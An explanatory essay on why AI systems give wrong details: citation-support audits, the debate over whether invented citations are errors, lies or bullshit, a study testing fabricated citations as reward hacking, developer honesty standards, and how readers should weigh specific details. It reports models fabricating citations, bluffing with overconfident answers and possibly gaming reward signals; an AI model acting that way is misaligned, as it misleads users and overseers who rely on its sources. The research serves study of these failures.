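The 20% figure is a better guide to wrong details than the 45% figure, because an answer could count towards the 45% just by attributing a true statement badly. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing. The journalists worked for organisations with an interest in how AI companies use their reporting, and the assistants they tested are now more than a year old.

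An earlier BBC study, published in February 2025, examined more directly how assistants used a source. It found that 19% of answers citing BBC material introduced factual errors, such as wrong numbers or dates. It also found that 13% of the quotations attributed to BBC articles were altered or didn't appear in the article.

### Working links that don't support the sentence

A citation helps a reader check a detail only if the cited page contains it. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models that searched the web and wrote reports with citations. They drew on a pool of 130 research questions and checked whether each citation's link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. A language model made the last two judgments. The table shows results for six of the models.

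| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Across the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked, but only 39% to 77% of citations supported their claims. Newer models weren't always better. Claude Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.2.

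The last column, which Onweller and colleagues call factual accuracy, measures whether the cited page supports each claim. A true claim fails if its citation leads to the wrong page, if the page doesn't cover the claim, or if the grader is unsure, so a score of 39% doesn't mean that 61% of the claims were false.

Two of their rules probably produce lower scores than a reader would give. When several sentences come before a single citation, the software assigns the citation to all of them, even if the writer meant it only for the last. It also checks each citation separately. If a sentence says a company has offices in Oslo and Turku and cites one page for each city, both citations can fail even though together they support the sentence.

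Other audits give different ranges. *DeepTRACE*, which examined AI search engines and deep research systems, found citation accuracy of 40% to 80%. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark where scores ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. The audits used different systems, questions and rules for assigning citations, so no single figure represents how often citations support their claims.

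The links in sourced answers don't always work. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* reports that 5% to 18% of the web addresses that models cited didn't load, depending on the system, and that 3% to 13% had probably never existed. Readers can tell something is wrong when a link is dead, but when it opens a relevant page, they have to search the text to discover that the cited figure isn't there.

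More searching can leave a model's claims less well supported by the sources it cites. Onweller and colleagues limited GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to between 2 and 150 tool calls, such as running a search or opening a page. With at most 2 calls, sources supported 78.6% of GPT-5.4's cited claims and 80.0% of Claude's. With up to 150, the figures were 16.7% and 57.9%. More than half of GPT-5.4's decline occurred as the limit rose from 2 to 10. The researchers attribute the decline to information overload, but longer reports with more specific claims might also explain it. Two models are too few to show how general the decline is.

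Their abstract also gives the average decline in the wrong unit, as "approximately 42%" instead of 42 percentage *points*. As a proportion of the starting figures, support fell by 79% for GPT-5.4 and 28% for Claude, or 53% on average. A summary that copied "42%" would mislead anyone who took it as a proportion.

The deep research systems that Hirsch and colleagues studied help to show where such failures begin. In AI-Q, a system from the chip company Nvidia, one model searches and summarises, another turns the results into notes, and a third, the orchestrator, assembles the report. Hirsch and colleagues compared each model's sentences with the material that this model had received, so that they could tell a new error from an inherited one. The note-taking model made mistakes in 71% of its sentences and the orchestrator in 31%. But not everything in the notes reaches the report, and 84.7%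 of the errors in the final reports began with the orchestrator. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were unsupported statements, and the rest were faults in its citations. (An automated judge made these classifications, and it matched human checkers on 76% of a sample of 50 sentences.)

Hirsch and colleagues then told the orchestrator not to use uncited information and gave it extracts from the original pages instead of another model's notes. The share of claims with adequate citations rose by about five percentage points, and the quality of the reports didn't fall.

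## Whether a false detail is a mistake, a lie or indifference to truth

A reader who looks up an article cited by a chatbot and finds that it doesn't exist may feel lied to. Whether the chatbot lied depends on how it produced the citation, and the reader can't tell that from the citation alone.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for evidence that naps improve memory, and it cites an article with two plausible authors, a real journal and an invented title. The table gives four ways to describe what happened.

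| Description | Definition | The invented citation |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Asserting something false that one takes to be true | The model has stored a faulty reference and repeats it |
| Lie | Asserting what one takes to be false, so that others believe it | The model's internal state marks the article as nonexistent, and it cites the article anyway |
| Bullshit | Speaking without regard for truth | Nothing that produced the citation depended on whether the article exists |
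| Clinical confabulation | Sincerely filling a gap in memory with a false account | The model lacks a reference, and a plausible one fills the gap |

Saying that a language model "takes a statement to be true" can mean that some internal state tracks whether the statement is true and affects what the model writes. This is a weaker notion than human belief, but researchers can test for it.

The false reference can be called an honest error only if it came from a source, such as an inaccurate bibliography in the training text. The term suits a real article cited with the wrong year better than a title the model put together itself.

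A lie requires more than the ability to recognise the statement as false. Muru Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 could recognise most of its own mistakes when asked about them separately. But a person who blurts out a wrong name and corrects it a moment later also recognises the mistake, and hasn't lied. To call the citation a lie, we would need evidence that the model's internal state already marked the article as nonexistent while the model was writing, and that the model cited the article to make the user believe it existed.

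Clinical confabulation comes closer, because the patient doesn't mean to deceive anyone. However, it is a symptom of damage, whereas a model invents titles by the same process that produces correct ones. (Kim and colleagues' label "confabulation" implies nothing about sincerity.)

### The argument that chatbots bullshit

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made "bullshit" a technical term in a 1986 essay. *Large language models and their big bullshit potential* (Fisher, 2024) gives four conditions from his account. Bullshitters don't care whether what they say is true, don't care what their audience believes, want the audience to think they are sincere, and aren't lying. Fisher's example is a politician who tells a town that its people make it wonderful, without knowing or caring whether that's true. A liar has to keep track of the truth to avoid it, but a bullshitter ignores it, so Frankfurt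 considered bullshit a greater enemy of truth than lies.

In 2024, three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, argued that ChatGPT's output is bullshit in this sense. Their argument has five steps:

1. An utterance is bullshit if the speaker is indifferent to whether it's true.
2. Developers design chatbots to produce convincing, human-like text, and any accuracy is a by-product.
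3. If a chatbot has no intentions, it has no intention to convey the truth.
4. If it does have intentions, they match its design, so it intends to be convincing and not to be accurate.
5. Either way, the chatbot is indifferent to truth, so its output is bullshit.

One objection to calling chatbots bullshitters is that a rock also has no intention to convey the truth, and nobody would call it one. Hicks and colleagues reply that a chatbot, unlike a rock, produces meaningful sentences that look like sincere answers.

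Hicks and colleagues argue that ChatGPT produces *soft bullshit*, which doesn't require any attempt to mislead people about what the speaker is doing. They suggest that it may also produce *hard bullshit*, which does require such an attempt, because its function is to imitate a person who has something to say. Developers shaped that function through a process resembling artificial selection, and some philosophers hold that selection can give a system something like intentions. Hicks and colleagues accept that this argument depends on contested views about minds. They are more confident that a person who passes on generated text without caring whether it's true, such as a student submitting an essay, is bullshitting.

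"ChatGPT is bullshit" argues that a chatbot's *true* statements are bullshit as well, since the same process produces them. This is also one of the paper's objections to the word "hallucination", which suggests that something unusual happens when the answer is false. The paper adds that the word encourages unsuccessful remedies, such as connecting a model to real sources. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, browsing removed most of the factual errors from GPT-5's biographies, which is evidence against this practical claim. But higher accuracy doesn't refute the philosophical argument, because a bullshitter with reliable sources will often be right.

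Fisher broadly agrees about the resemblance but thinks the argument reaches its conclusion too quickly, because indifference may be an attitude in its own right and not just the absence of one. A system without intentions may also not be saying anything, just as wind in the trees can sound like "shhh" without telling anyone to be quiet.

Fisher defines bullshitting by how an answer is produced rather than by the speaker's attitude. A model engages in "mindless bullshitting" if it responds to a request for facts with content it hasn't assessed for truth. Under this definition, a chatbot may bullshit in one answer and not in the next.

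In October 2023, Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time that John Major, the former British prime minister, fell in a pond. Fisher knew of no such incident, but ChatGPT placed it in the summer of 1992 and added photographers and a good-natured smile. In November, it answered the same prompt by saying there was no record of the event. Other users could still get false stories, so the change is poor evidence that OpenAI had made ChatGPT check its drafts against an outside source. Fisher argues that a model that does this isn't bullshitting, even if the source is bad and the answer is wrong.

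Searching for sources doesn't always mean that a model's claims get checked. A deep research system may read dozens of pages and then write a sentence that none of them supports. If nothing compares that sentence with the pages, it is as unchecked as a title the model invented from memory.

### Signals and rewards that track the truth

The weakest step in Hicks and colleagues' argument is the claim that chatbots aim only to be convincing. That claim fits pretraining better than a finished chatbot.

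One reply is that a model's output depends at least partly on the information it has stored, if internal signals of that information affect whether it answers. Features that signal an unfamiliar name help determine whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers, and classifiers have identified right answers from the internal states of models that kept giving wrong ones.

Another reply is that developers often reward correct answers during post-training. Hicks and colleagues suggest that a selection process can give a chatbot an intention to seem human. By the same reasoning, rewarding correct answers should give it an intention to be correct, at least on subjects where the developer's grader checks the answers.

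Their defenders have good responses to both. A model may contain a useful signal without acting on it. Nguyen and colleagues' classifier, for instance, was better than the models at choosing whether to answer or abstain. Haiku's signal also tracked whether a *name* was familiar, which is why the model credited Andrej Karpathy with a paper he didn't write. As far as we know, nothing in that process checked the title.

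Rewarding correct answers doesn't rule out bluffing. A student who bluffs on an exam also earns marks for correct answers and answers correctly when possible. The bluffing shows only when the student doesn't know the answer, and scoring by accuracy makes a guess worth more than a blank. When graders can't check an answer, the reward depends on how true it looks. Hicks and colleagues had already acknowledged that a bullshitter can be right more often than chance, since true statements tend to be convincing.

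The dispute is easier to settle for one detail than for a whole model. When a chatbot names the capital of France, its answer depends on a fact it has stored and can recall. When it invents a paper, the author names and journal may depend on what it has learned about the field, but it produces the title without using any information about whether such a paper exists. "Indifference to truth" fairly describes how it produced the title, if the phrase refers to that process and not to an attitude.

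### Fake citations as reward hacking

*Reward hacking* is earning a reward without doing the task it was meant to encourage. If training rewards answers for having citations but nobody checks them, citing an invented article earns as much as citing a real one. The disregard for truth would then be in how developers set the reward, whatever attitudes the model may have.

Naboulsi publicly registered predictions and then tested this idea with 900 questions about US federal case law, academic research and medicine. A third of the questions concerned well-known works, a third concerned obscure works cited only 2 to 49 times, and a third had no correct citation.

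The obscure and unanswerable questions were meant to distinguish between two explanations for fabrication. A model is unlikely to have memorised an obscure article, so it should be about as unable to cite one as to cite a nonexistent article. Naboulsi reasoned that if models fabricate only because they lack the reference, they should behave similarly on both kinds of question. If training has rewarded fabrication, they should behave differently, because an honest answer would differ between the two.

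A model that has stored nothing about either article may be unable to tell which kind of question it has been asked, so rewarding fabrication might not produce the predicted difference. Not finding that difference is therefore only weak evidence against reward hacking.

The first test compared 12 versions of open-weight models, from three families at four points in training each. Naboulsi predicted that fabrication would rise most steeply for obscure works. For those works, the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation rose from 4.8% after pretraining to 56.7% in the final versions. But the rise was about as steep for well-known works, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. With three more models added, fabrication rose slightly less steeply for obscure works than for well-known ones. It also rose more slowly for unanswerable questions, perhaps because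 those rates started high and had less room to grow.

Most of the increase appeared during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers and receives no reward. Training on preferences added to it, and the last stage added nothing. That timing doesn't fit the simple explanation that rewards teach models to fabricate. The low starting rate is also misleading, because pretrained models seldom cited anything. One gave a citation in only 5% of its answers, compared with 76% for its final version.

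The second test changed the prompt but kept each model's weights fixed. Asking for at least two citations raised the estimated share of post-trained models' answers that contained a fabrication from 34% to 74%. It lowered the share for pretrained models from 9% to 1%, mostly because they stopped citing. This contrast was the study's clearest result, but one of the models added later, a pretrained version of Qwen2.5, fabricated more when asked for citations, like the post-trained models.

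A longer answer has more room for false references, so Naboulsi also tried a prompt that asked for a long answer without mentioning sources. Post-trained models fabricated in about 45% of those answers, so length explains only part of the increase. The number of citations explains more of it. An answer counted as fabricated if even one reference was false, and models gave more references when asked for sources. When Naboulsi adjusted for the number of citations in the larger set of models, the effect shrank considerably but didn't disappear.

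Prompts could also steer the models the other way. Telling them that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation cut the share of all answers containing any citation from 68%, for the bare question, to 32%.

For the third test, Naboulsi looked for a signal of fabrication in the internal states of Tülu 3, an eight-billion-parameter model. Classifiers had to pick out the fabricated citation from a pair containing one real and one fabricated citation. A classifier trained on ordinary true and false statements was right 43% of the time, where chance is 50%. One trained on citations from other questions was right 89% of the time. Question difficulty didn't explain this, because a measure of difficulty did barely better than chance.

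The model's internal states differ when it writes a real reference and a false one, which counts against the view that nothing inside a model separates the two cases. But the classifier may be detecting something like familiar wording, and the test can't show that the signal affects what the model writes. It also doesn't support the idea that the model lies. Naboulsi used a compressed copy of the smaller model.

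The fourth test asked whether a grader that never checks citations would favour models that fabricate more. As a stand-in for the reward, Naboulsi trained a simple preference model on surface features such as the number of citations, their format and whether the author names looked plausible. Given pairs of answers from a different model family, it preferred the fully trained version to the pretrained one 86% of the time. When both answers had the same number of citations, the figure fell to 52%, and nearly all of the pairs were ties. The preference model was evidently responding to the number of citations rather than to convincing scholarly detail. No developer used this model as a reward, so the result shows only that such a reward would favour fabrication.

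Naboulsi answers the study's question with "possibly, but not proven". The main alternative to reward exploitation is that post-trained models are better at following instructions. A model that has learned to supply citations on request but can't check them will fabricate as a side effect, even if it isn't exploiting a reward. Telling the two explanations apart would require training otherwise identical models with different rewards.

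The fabrication rates are rough, partly because a language model judged whether each citation was real. In a sample that Naboulsi labelled by hand, the checking process caught 78% of the fabricated citations, and 22% of those it flagged weren't fabricated. Partway through the study, the model also began labelling citations as fabricated more readily. Errors of this size are unlikely to explain a jump from 34% to 74%, but they make either figure unreliable on its own. The study tested no closed commercial models, so it can't show how today's leading chatbots behave.

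### What developers ask of their models

The *Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how OpenAI wants the models behind ChatGPT and its other products to behave, including when they are uncertain. It ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. The first version already listed "Express uncertainty" as a default behaviour.

The distinction between a lie and a careless guess matters under OpenAI's Model Spec. The February 2025 version, which Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, gave "Do not lie" more authority than "Express uncertainty", which was only a guideline. An invented citation made as a careless guess would therefore have broken the weaker rule.

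OpenAI's ranking rules out scoring by accuracy alone, which treats a wrong answer and no answer as equally bad. But it doesn't specify how much better one outcome is than another. The penalty for a wrong answer could be tiny or huge, so two models could both follow the ranking and still differ greatly in how often they invent a citation.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026) sets out Anthropic's standard. Under this standard, Claude should be truthful, sincerely asserting only what it believes to be true, and calibrated, conveying neither more nor less confidence than it has. The honesty rules cover Claude's own assertions, so a false statement in a story that a user requested doesn't break them. The document also states that an unhelpful response is never automatically the safe choice, so Claude can't meet the standard just by abstaining.

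Hicks and colleagues would object that a chatbot has no beliefs or confidence for these rules to apply to. Askell and colleagues say they use human terms partly because they expect Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts. Either way, researchers can test the rule about confidence by measuring calibration.

A single answer can't show whether a model meets that standard, because even a well-calibrated model can occasionally give a false citation without hedging. Researchers would need many answers, sorted by how confident they sound. If a model gave 1,000 unhedged citations and 300 of the articles didn't exist, it would be conveying far too much confidence, whatever its internal states. The questions should include obscure and unanswerable ones, since a model that is well calibrated on famous papers might not be on others.

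Another test is how a model responds to pressure from the prompt. Asking for two sources gives a model no new knowledge, so it shouldn't make the model more willing to present an invented article as real. The post-trained models in Naboulsi's study do appear to become more willing, although part of the increase in invented articles came from giving more citations per answer.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) presents tests of how well models follow OpenAI's Model Spec. Anthropic has an evaluation called Constitutional Adherence, and hugobowne's summary of *Claude's Constitution* includes calibration among the qualities it covers. A grader can check the facts in a single response and see whether it hedges. To judge whether the response expressed the right amount of doubt, the grader also needs to know how often the model is correct on similar questions.

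Evidence about lying would have to come from inside the model. Researchers would first need to find an internal state that marks an article as nonexistent, not merely unfamiliar. They could then alter that state, as Anthropic's researchers did with Haiku's "known answer" features, and check whether the citation changes. If it didn't, the state probably played no part in producing the citation, and calling it a lie would be a mistake. "Lie" would be a reasonable description if the model presented the article as real *because* the state marked it as nonexistent, and did so only when a user was likely to be deceived.

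## What a reader can infer from a fluent, specific answer

A reader sees only the answer, not the model's internal states. People judge human writers partly by their details. For example, an exact figure suggests that the writer looked it up, and one wrong figure suggests that others may be wrong too. But a language model can give an exact figure without having looked it up. Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, surveys the strategies people use to judge familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new challenge.

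### What an exact figure is worth

Suppose a local history gives 14 May 1847 as the day a mill opened. A careful writer who had found the date in a record would probably give it. One who hadn't would write "in the 1840s" or leave it out. Say the writer has found the date for 60% of mills, and gives an exact date for 95% of those mills and 5% of the rest. When an exact date appears, the chance that the writer had found it is

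0.60 × 0.95 / (0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.05) ≈ 97%

Now take a model that can also recall the date for 60% of mills, but gives an exact date for 98% of those and 90% of the rest. The chance that it has recalled the date it gives is

0.60 × 0.98 / (0.60 × 0.98 + 0.40 × 0.90) ≈ 62%

An exact date raises the reader's estimate that the source has the fact by 37 percentage points for the writer and by 2 for the model. The rise depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which is the rate of exact dates when the source has the fact divided by the rate when it lacks it. The ratio is 19 for the writer and about 1.09 for the model, which is close to 1, the value at which an exact date would be no evidence.

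Those rates are invented, but Kalai and colleagues' SimpleQA results show the same effect in real models. OpenAI's o4-mini rarely abstained, and its answers were hardly more likely to be right than when it was told to guess. GPT-5 mini abstained on most questions, and 43% of the answers it gave were right, about twice its success rate when told to guess. An answer from GPT-5 mini was therefore some evidence that it had learned the fact, because it often abstained when it hadn't.

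Some parts of a date can also deserve more trust than others. Ellinger and Groh asked models for the birth and death dates of people on Wikipedia's list of vital articles, which covers prominent figures from many fields and periods. They then scored the same answers again, counting only the year.

| Model | Correct as given | Correct to the year |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 3B | 38% | 75% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50% | 83% |
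| Qwen3.5-9B | 61% | 84% |

Between 59% and 67% of the responses that weren't correct became correct when the scoring ignored the day and month. Some of these gave a day for a person whose Wikidata entry has only a year, which the scoring treats as an error. Still, a reader who sees "14 May 1847" should usually trust the year more than the day, though even the year may be a guess if the date is for an obscure mill.

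Exact dates would be better evidence if models gave them only when they had good support. To train this behaviour, Ellinger and Groh sampled 20 answers to each question about a date or place, found the most precise value that at least 16 of them shared, and trained the model to give that value. Accuracy on dates rose from 38% to 70% for Ministral and from 50% to 63% for Gemma. On other kinds of question, the trained models gave less precise answers more often when the original model's confidence had been low, though the strength of this link varied a lot. For Qwen on one set of questions, the odds of a less precise answer were 11 times as high at low confidence as at high confidence. For a smaller model, LFM2.5-1.2B, they were only 1.3 times as high on SimpleQA.

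An exact date from a model trained this way should be better evidence than one from the original model. But the training rewards agreement between samples, not truth, so the model will still state a false date exactly if its samples consistently agree on it.

Less precision also has drawbacks. "The mill opened in the nineteenth century" is hard to get wrong but of little use to a local historian. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) rewrites uncertain claims in more general terms and reports a clear trade-off between factuality and specificity on SimpleQA. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026), which adjusts the precision of each claim in a longer answer, warns that vagueness alone could make a weak system look trustworthy.

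### What readers notice

In a 2026 study at Radboud University, people who had passed a quiz on *The Lord of the Rings* judged conversations that varied in fluency and in whether they contained errors. They rated fluent wrong answers about as highly as curt correct ones, and most missed the errors. Ignorance of the story is a less likely explanation because they had passed the quiz, although someone could pass without knowing a particular detail.

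Wrong details can also make people less willing to admit they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) report five experiments with 3,132 people. Each person answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Some could consult an AI model, whose answers were almost always wrong because the researchers had chosen details that online text rarely mentions.

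In the experiment that also measured confidence, people without the model declined 17% of the questions and got 28% right, with an average confidence of 30. People with access to it declined 1% and got 10% right, with an average confidence of 76. Paying people ten cents for each right answer and deducting ten for each wrong one raised accuracy with the model to 17%, still below the 33% that people without it achieved under the same payments. In another experiment, the model's answer appeared automatically, and the share of questions people declined fell from 35% to 1%.

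These results don't show how often chatbots mislead people, because the researchers picked questions that the model got wrong. They also don't isolate the effect of specificity, since nobody received a vague answer for comparison.

In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked 304 people to judge factual claims and opinions before and after reading an AI response. The researchers varied how many facts, statistics and citations the response contained and how confident it sounded, from doubtful to very confident. Detailed responses in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs most. Very confident responses also changed how strongly people held their beliefs but were less likely to make them switch sides. A mild hedge may therefore make a wrong detail more persuasive.

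Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had people think aloud while using a language model, and found that supporting details and inconsistencies both affected how much people relied on its answers. If the invented details in a wrong answer are consistent, readers see apparent support and no inconsistency to warn them. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people put more trust in a more conversational chatbot, even when its information was wrong.

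People can be much better at spotting errors when they have just seen what the text describes. In an EEG study of 27 people, *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) showed participants an image for six seconds, then a one-sentence AI description of it, one word at a time. Over 120 trials each, participants correctly judged whether the description matched the image 84% of the time.

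That figure probably doesn't apply to ordinary reading. The participants had seen the evidence seconds earlier, whereas someone reading a biography usually has no birth record to check. The participants also knew to look for a mismatch in every sentence, and half the sentences contained one.

The 84% also counts both the false sentences people caught and the true ones they accepted. Zhu and colleagues report rates of 86% to 91% for the three types of error. If those rates cover only false sentences, people must have wrongly rejected about a fifth of the true ones. Suppose a reader judged 1,000 details with the same accuracy and only 20 were false. The reader would flag about 18 of the false details and almost 200 of the true ones, so fewer than one in ten flagged details would be wrong. A reader who learned this would probably become less suspicious and miss more errors.

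Participants' brain activity differed between correct words and errors they noticed, but the researchers found no significant difference between correct words and errors that went unnoticed. Classifiers trained on the recordings did little better than chance at telling those two apart. This suggests that a reader can't rely on a vague sense that something is off. But each participant missed only a few errors, and the study could rule out medium or large differences but not small ones.

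### From one wrong detail to the rest of the answer

How much should finding one error lower a reader's trust in the rest of an answer? Suppose an answer describes the life of a little-known mathematician and then proves one of her theorems. The reader thinks there is a 70% chance that the model learned the facts of her life well. If it did, each biographical detail is 98% likely to be right. If it didn't, each is only 60% likely to be right. The proof depends much less on how well the model learned her biography, so suppose it is 97% likely to be right in the first case and 95% in the second.

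The reader checks her year of birth and finds that it's wrong. The chance that the model has stored her life badly rises from 30% to

0.30 × 0.40 / (0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.02) ≈ 90%

The table shows what this does to the rest of the answer, and what would have happened if the year had been right.

| Chance of being right | Before the check | If the year is right | If the year is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
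| Another biographical detail | 87% | 90% | 64% |
| The proof | 96% | 97% | 95% |

The wrong year is strong evidence that the stated university and date of death are also wrong, but hardly any evidence that the proof is wrong. It changes the reader's estimate far more than a correct year would have, because the reader expected the year to be correct.

An error in one detail is a reason to doubt other details that could be wrong for the same reason. If a model gets a person's birthday wrong because few texts mention that person, its training data probably contains little about the person's schooling either. If it took its facts from a page about someone else with the same name, every fact from that page is suspect, however well known the person is.

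Several errors can also follow from a single slip. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, which are models with access to tools, on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. With web access, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 made a sign error early in a set of linked problems, and the error spread through the set. Largely because of this set, GLM solved only 21 problems with web access, compared with 26 without it. Treating each of those failures as separate evidence of poor ability would count one mistake several times.

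Other errors are only weak evidence that the rest of the work is wrong. In one problem, Claude Opus 5.5 used starting data from a relevant paper it had found instead of the data specified in the question. It didn't make this mistake when it had no web access. A reader who finds an error like this can keep the method, correct the data and redo the calculation.

A wrong date can still ruin an argument that relies on it. If the answer uses a 1931 publication date to argue that the mathematician proved the theorem before a rival, but her paper appeared in 1935, that conclusion may be wrong even though the reasoning was valid. The reader has to work out how the conclusion depends on the date.

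The apparent error may also be in the reader's source. Chandra's group at first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong, but those answers all turned out to be right once the experts corrected subtle mistakes in their own solutions. If a model and a reference book are each right 98% of the time and err independently, they are about equally likely to be wrong when they disagree.

### What can be worked out and what has to be known

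In the same tests, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 physics problems at an average cost of under $3 each. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The answers were hard-to-guess numbers, and as far as the researchers knew, none was publicly available. The model failed only to find an equation that would produce a given curve, a problem no other model solved either.

Yet a month earlier, the same model had a net score of 44 on AA-Omniscience, so it had answered at most 72% of the questions correctly.

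The two results are compatible because a physics answer follows from the question and known methods, while a birthday doesn't follow from anything else about a person. An agent can check a physics answer, but not a birthday, by running the calculation numerically, trying a simple special case, or deriving the result another way. If the answer is wrong, these checks will often disagree with it.

Many of the problems tested memory as well as reasoning, because they required formulas from the literature. Astra still solved 46 of the 50 without web access. Chandra and colleagues conclude that leading models have memorised much of the theoretical physics literature. But checking the units or a familiar special case can expose a misremembered formula, and there is no such check for a misremembered day of the month.

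Many answers combine reasoning with recalled facts. Calculating an age at death takes only simple arithmetic, but the model has to know both dates. A model can also get a difficult derivation right and then cite a paper that doesn't exist. The sound derivation is almost no evidence that the paper is real, though a reader who has checked the derivation may be inclined to trust the citation too.

### Whether wrong details show a lack of understanding

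Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* argues that nothing in a chatbot's process checks whether its text is true, which is a reason to doubt that the model understands that text. Wrong details seem to support that doubt, since we would expect a person who understood a subject to get the basic facts right.

Whether a factual error suggests that a model doesn't understand a subject depends on the detail it got wrong. Understanding a subject is at least partly the ability to see what follows from what, such as how to adapt a method to a new case or why two statements can't both be true. Nobody can work out a person's birthday this way. Similarly, a historian who explains why two countries signed a treaty but gets the day wrong understands the treaty better than someone who has memorised only the day. Whether a model gets a birthday right is therefore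 very weak evidence of whether it understands the subject.

Errors that the available information rules out are better evidence that a system doesn't grasp how facts fit together, because it could have avoided them without learning any new facts. For example, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 both applied formulas for a five-dimensional spacetime to a problem about a four-dimensional one. Chandra and colleagues count this among the mistakes an expert would find obvious. A biography that has someone graduating before their birth would be a similar failure.

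By the same standard, Astra's results are good evidence of understanding in this practical sense, at least for well-defined calculations. Chandra and colleagues think current agents are still poor at choosing interesting problems and at changing direction when a problem proves too hard, though they base this on experience rather than measurements.

Astra and the other agents could write and run scripts to test their work, so the premise that nothing checks the text is also too broad. A person who answers from memory doesn't usually check each statement either, but may still understand the subject. A model that confidently gives a wrong birthday shows poor judgment about what it knows, which is a different failing from not understanding the subject.

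Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* separately argues that models work with patterns in text and have no access to the world the text describes. This would be just as true of a model that never got a detail wrong, so wrong details aren't evidence for it. The article's concept of "epistemia", the mistake of treating plausible language as a substitute for truth, is more useful to a reader.

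### Which details to check

Which detail to check first depends on how much harm an error would do as well as how likely it is. Suppose an answer about a legal claim has a 20% chance of giving the wrong year for a law's passage and a 3% chance of giving the wrong filing deadline. If a wrong deadline would do 100 times as much harm as a wrong year, the expected harm is 15 times as great for the deadline.

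Among details that matter equally, the best ones to check are those that can't be worked out from the rest of the answer, such as an exact day, a page number, the wording of a quotation or the title of a cited article. A reader can often test a total or an age by redoing the arithmetic, though the figures used may need checking too.

If a reader can check only one detail, the most useful one is a detail the model would probably get wrong if it knew little about the subject. In a biography of Karpathy, his field would be a poor choice, because even a model that had invented his publications would probably get it right. Checking the title of one of his papers would tell the reader more about whether the other titles are correct.

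In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) found that some people with access to fact-checking tools always checked a chatbot's answers and others never did. Participants who consulted additional AI sources tended to be more accurate. But a second chatbot may repeat the first one's mistake, as nearly all the models that Dasu and colleagues tested did with one invented software package.

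Asking the model how confident it is takes less effort than searching, and Zong and colleagues' prompts show that stated confidence can help reduce errors. But *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reports that when models rate their confidence from 0 to 100, the ratings reflect how committed they are to an answer more than whether it is right. Asking for caution about precision doesn't help much either. When Ellinger and Groh told their untrained models to give only as much detail as they could reliably support, accuracy on dates rose by 7 percentage points for Gemma and by about 1 for Ministral and Qwen.

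A model that is confident in one answer may also be equally confident in others that contradict it. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) measured GPT-4.1's confidence in its own answer to each SimpleQA question and in ten alternatives. If only one answer can be right, the eleven figures should add up to no more than 100%. The total tended to be higher when GPT-4.1's own answer was wrong, which fits the paper's hypothesis that a model is more suggestible when uncertain.

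A reader can try a simple version of this test on the little-known Finnish composer whose birthplace the model gave as Helsinki. The reader asks in one new chat how likely it is that the composer was born in Helsinki, and asks the same about Turku in another. If the model gives 80% for both, the reader has little reason to trust either figure. If it gives 80% for Helsinki and 5% for Turku, its answers are consistent but favor the wrong city, because the composer was born in Turku.
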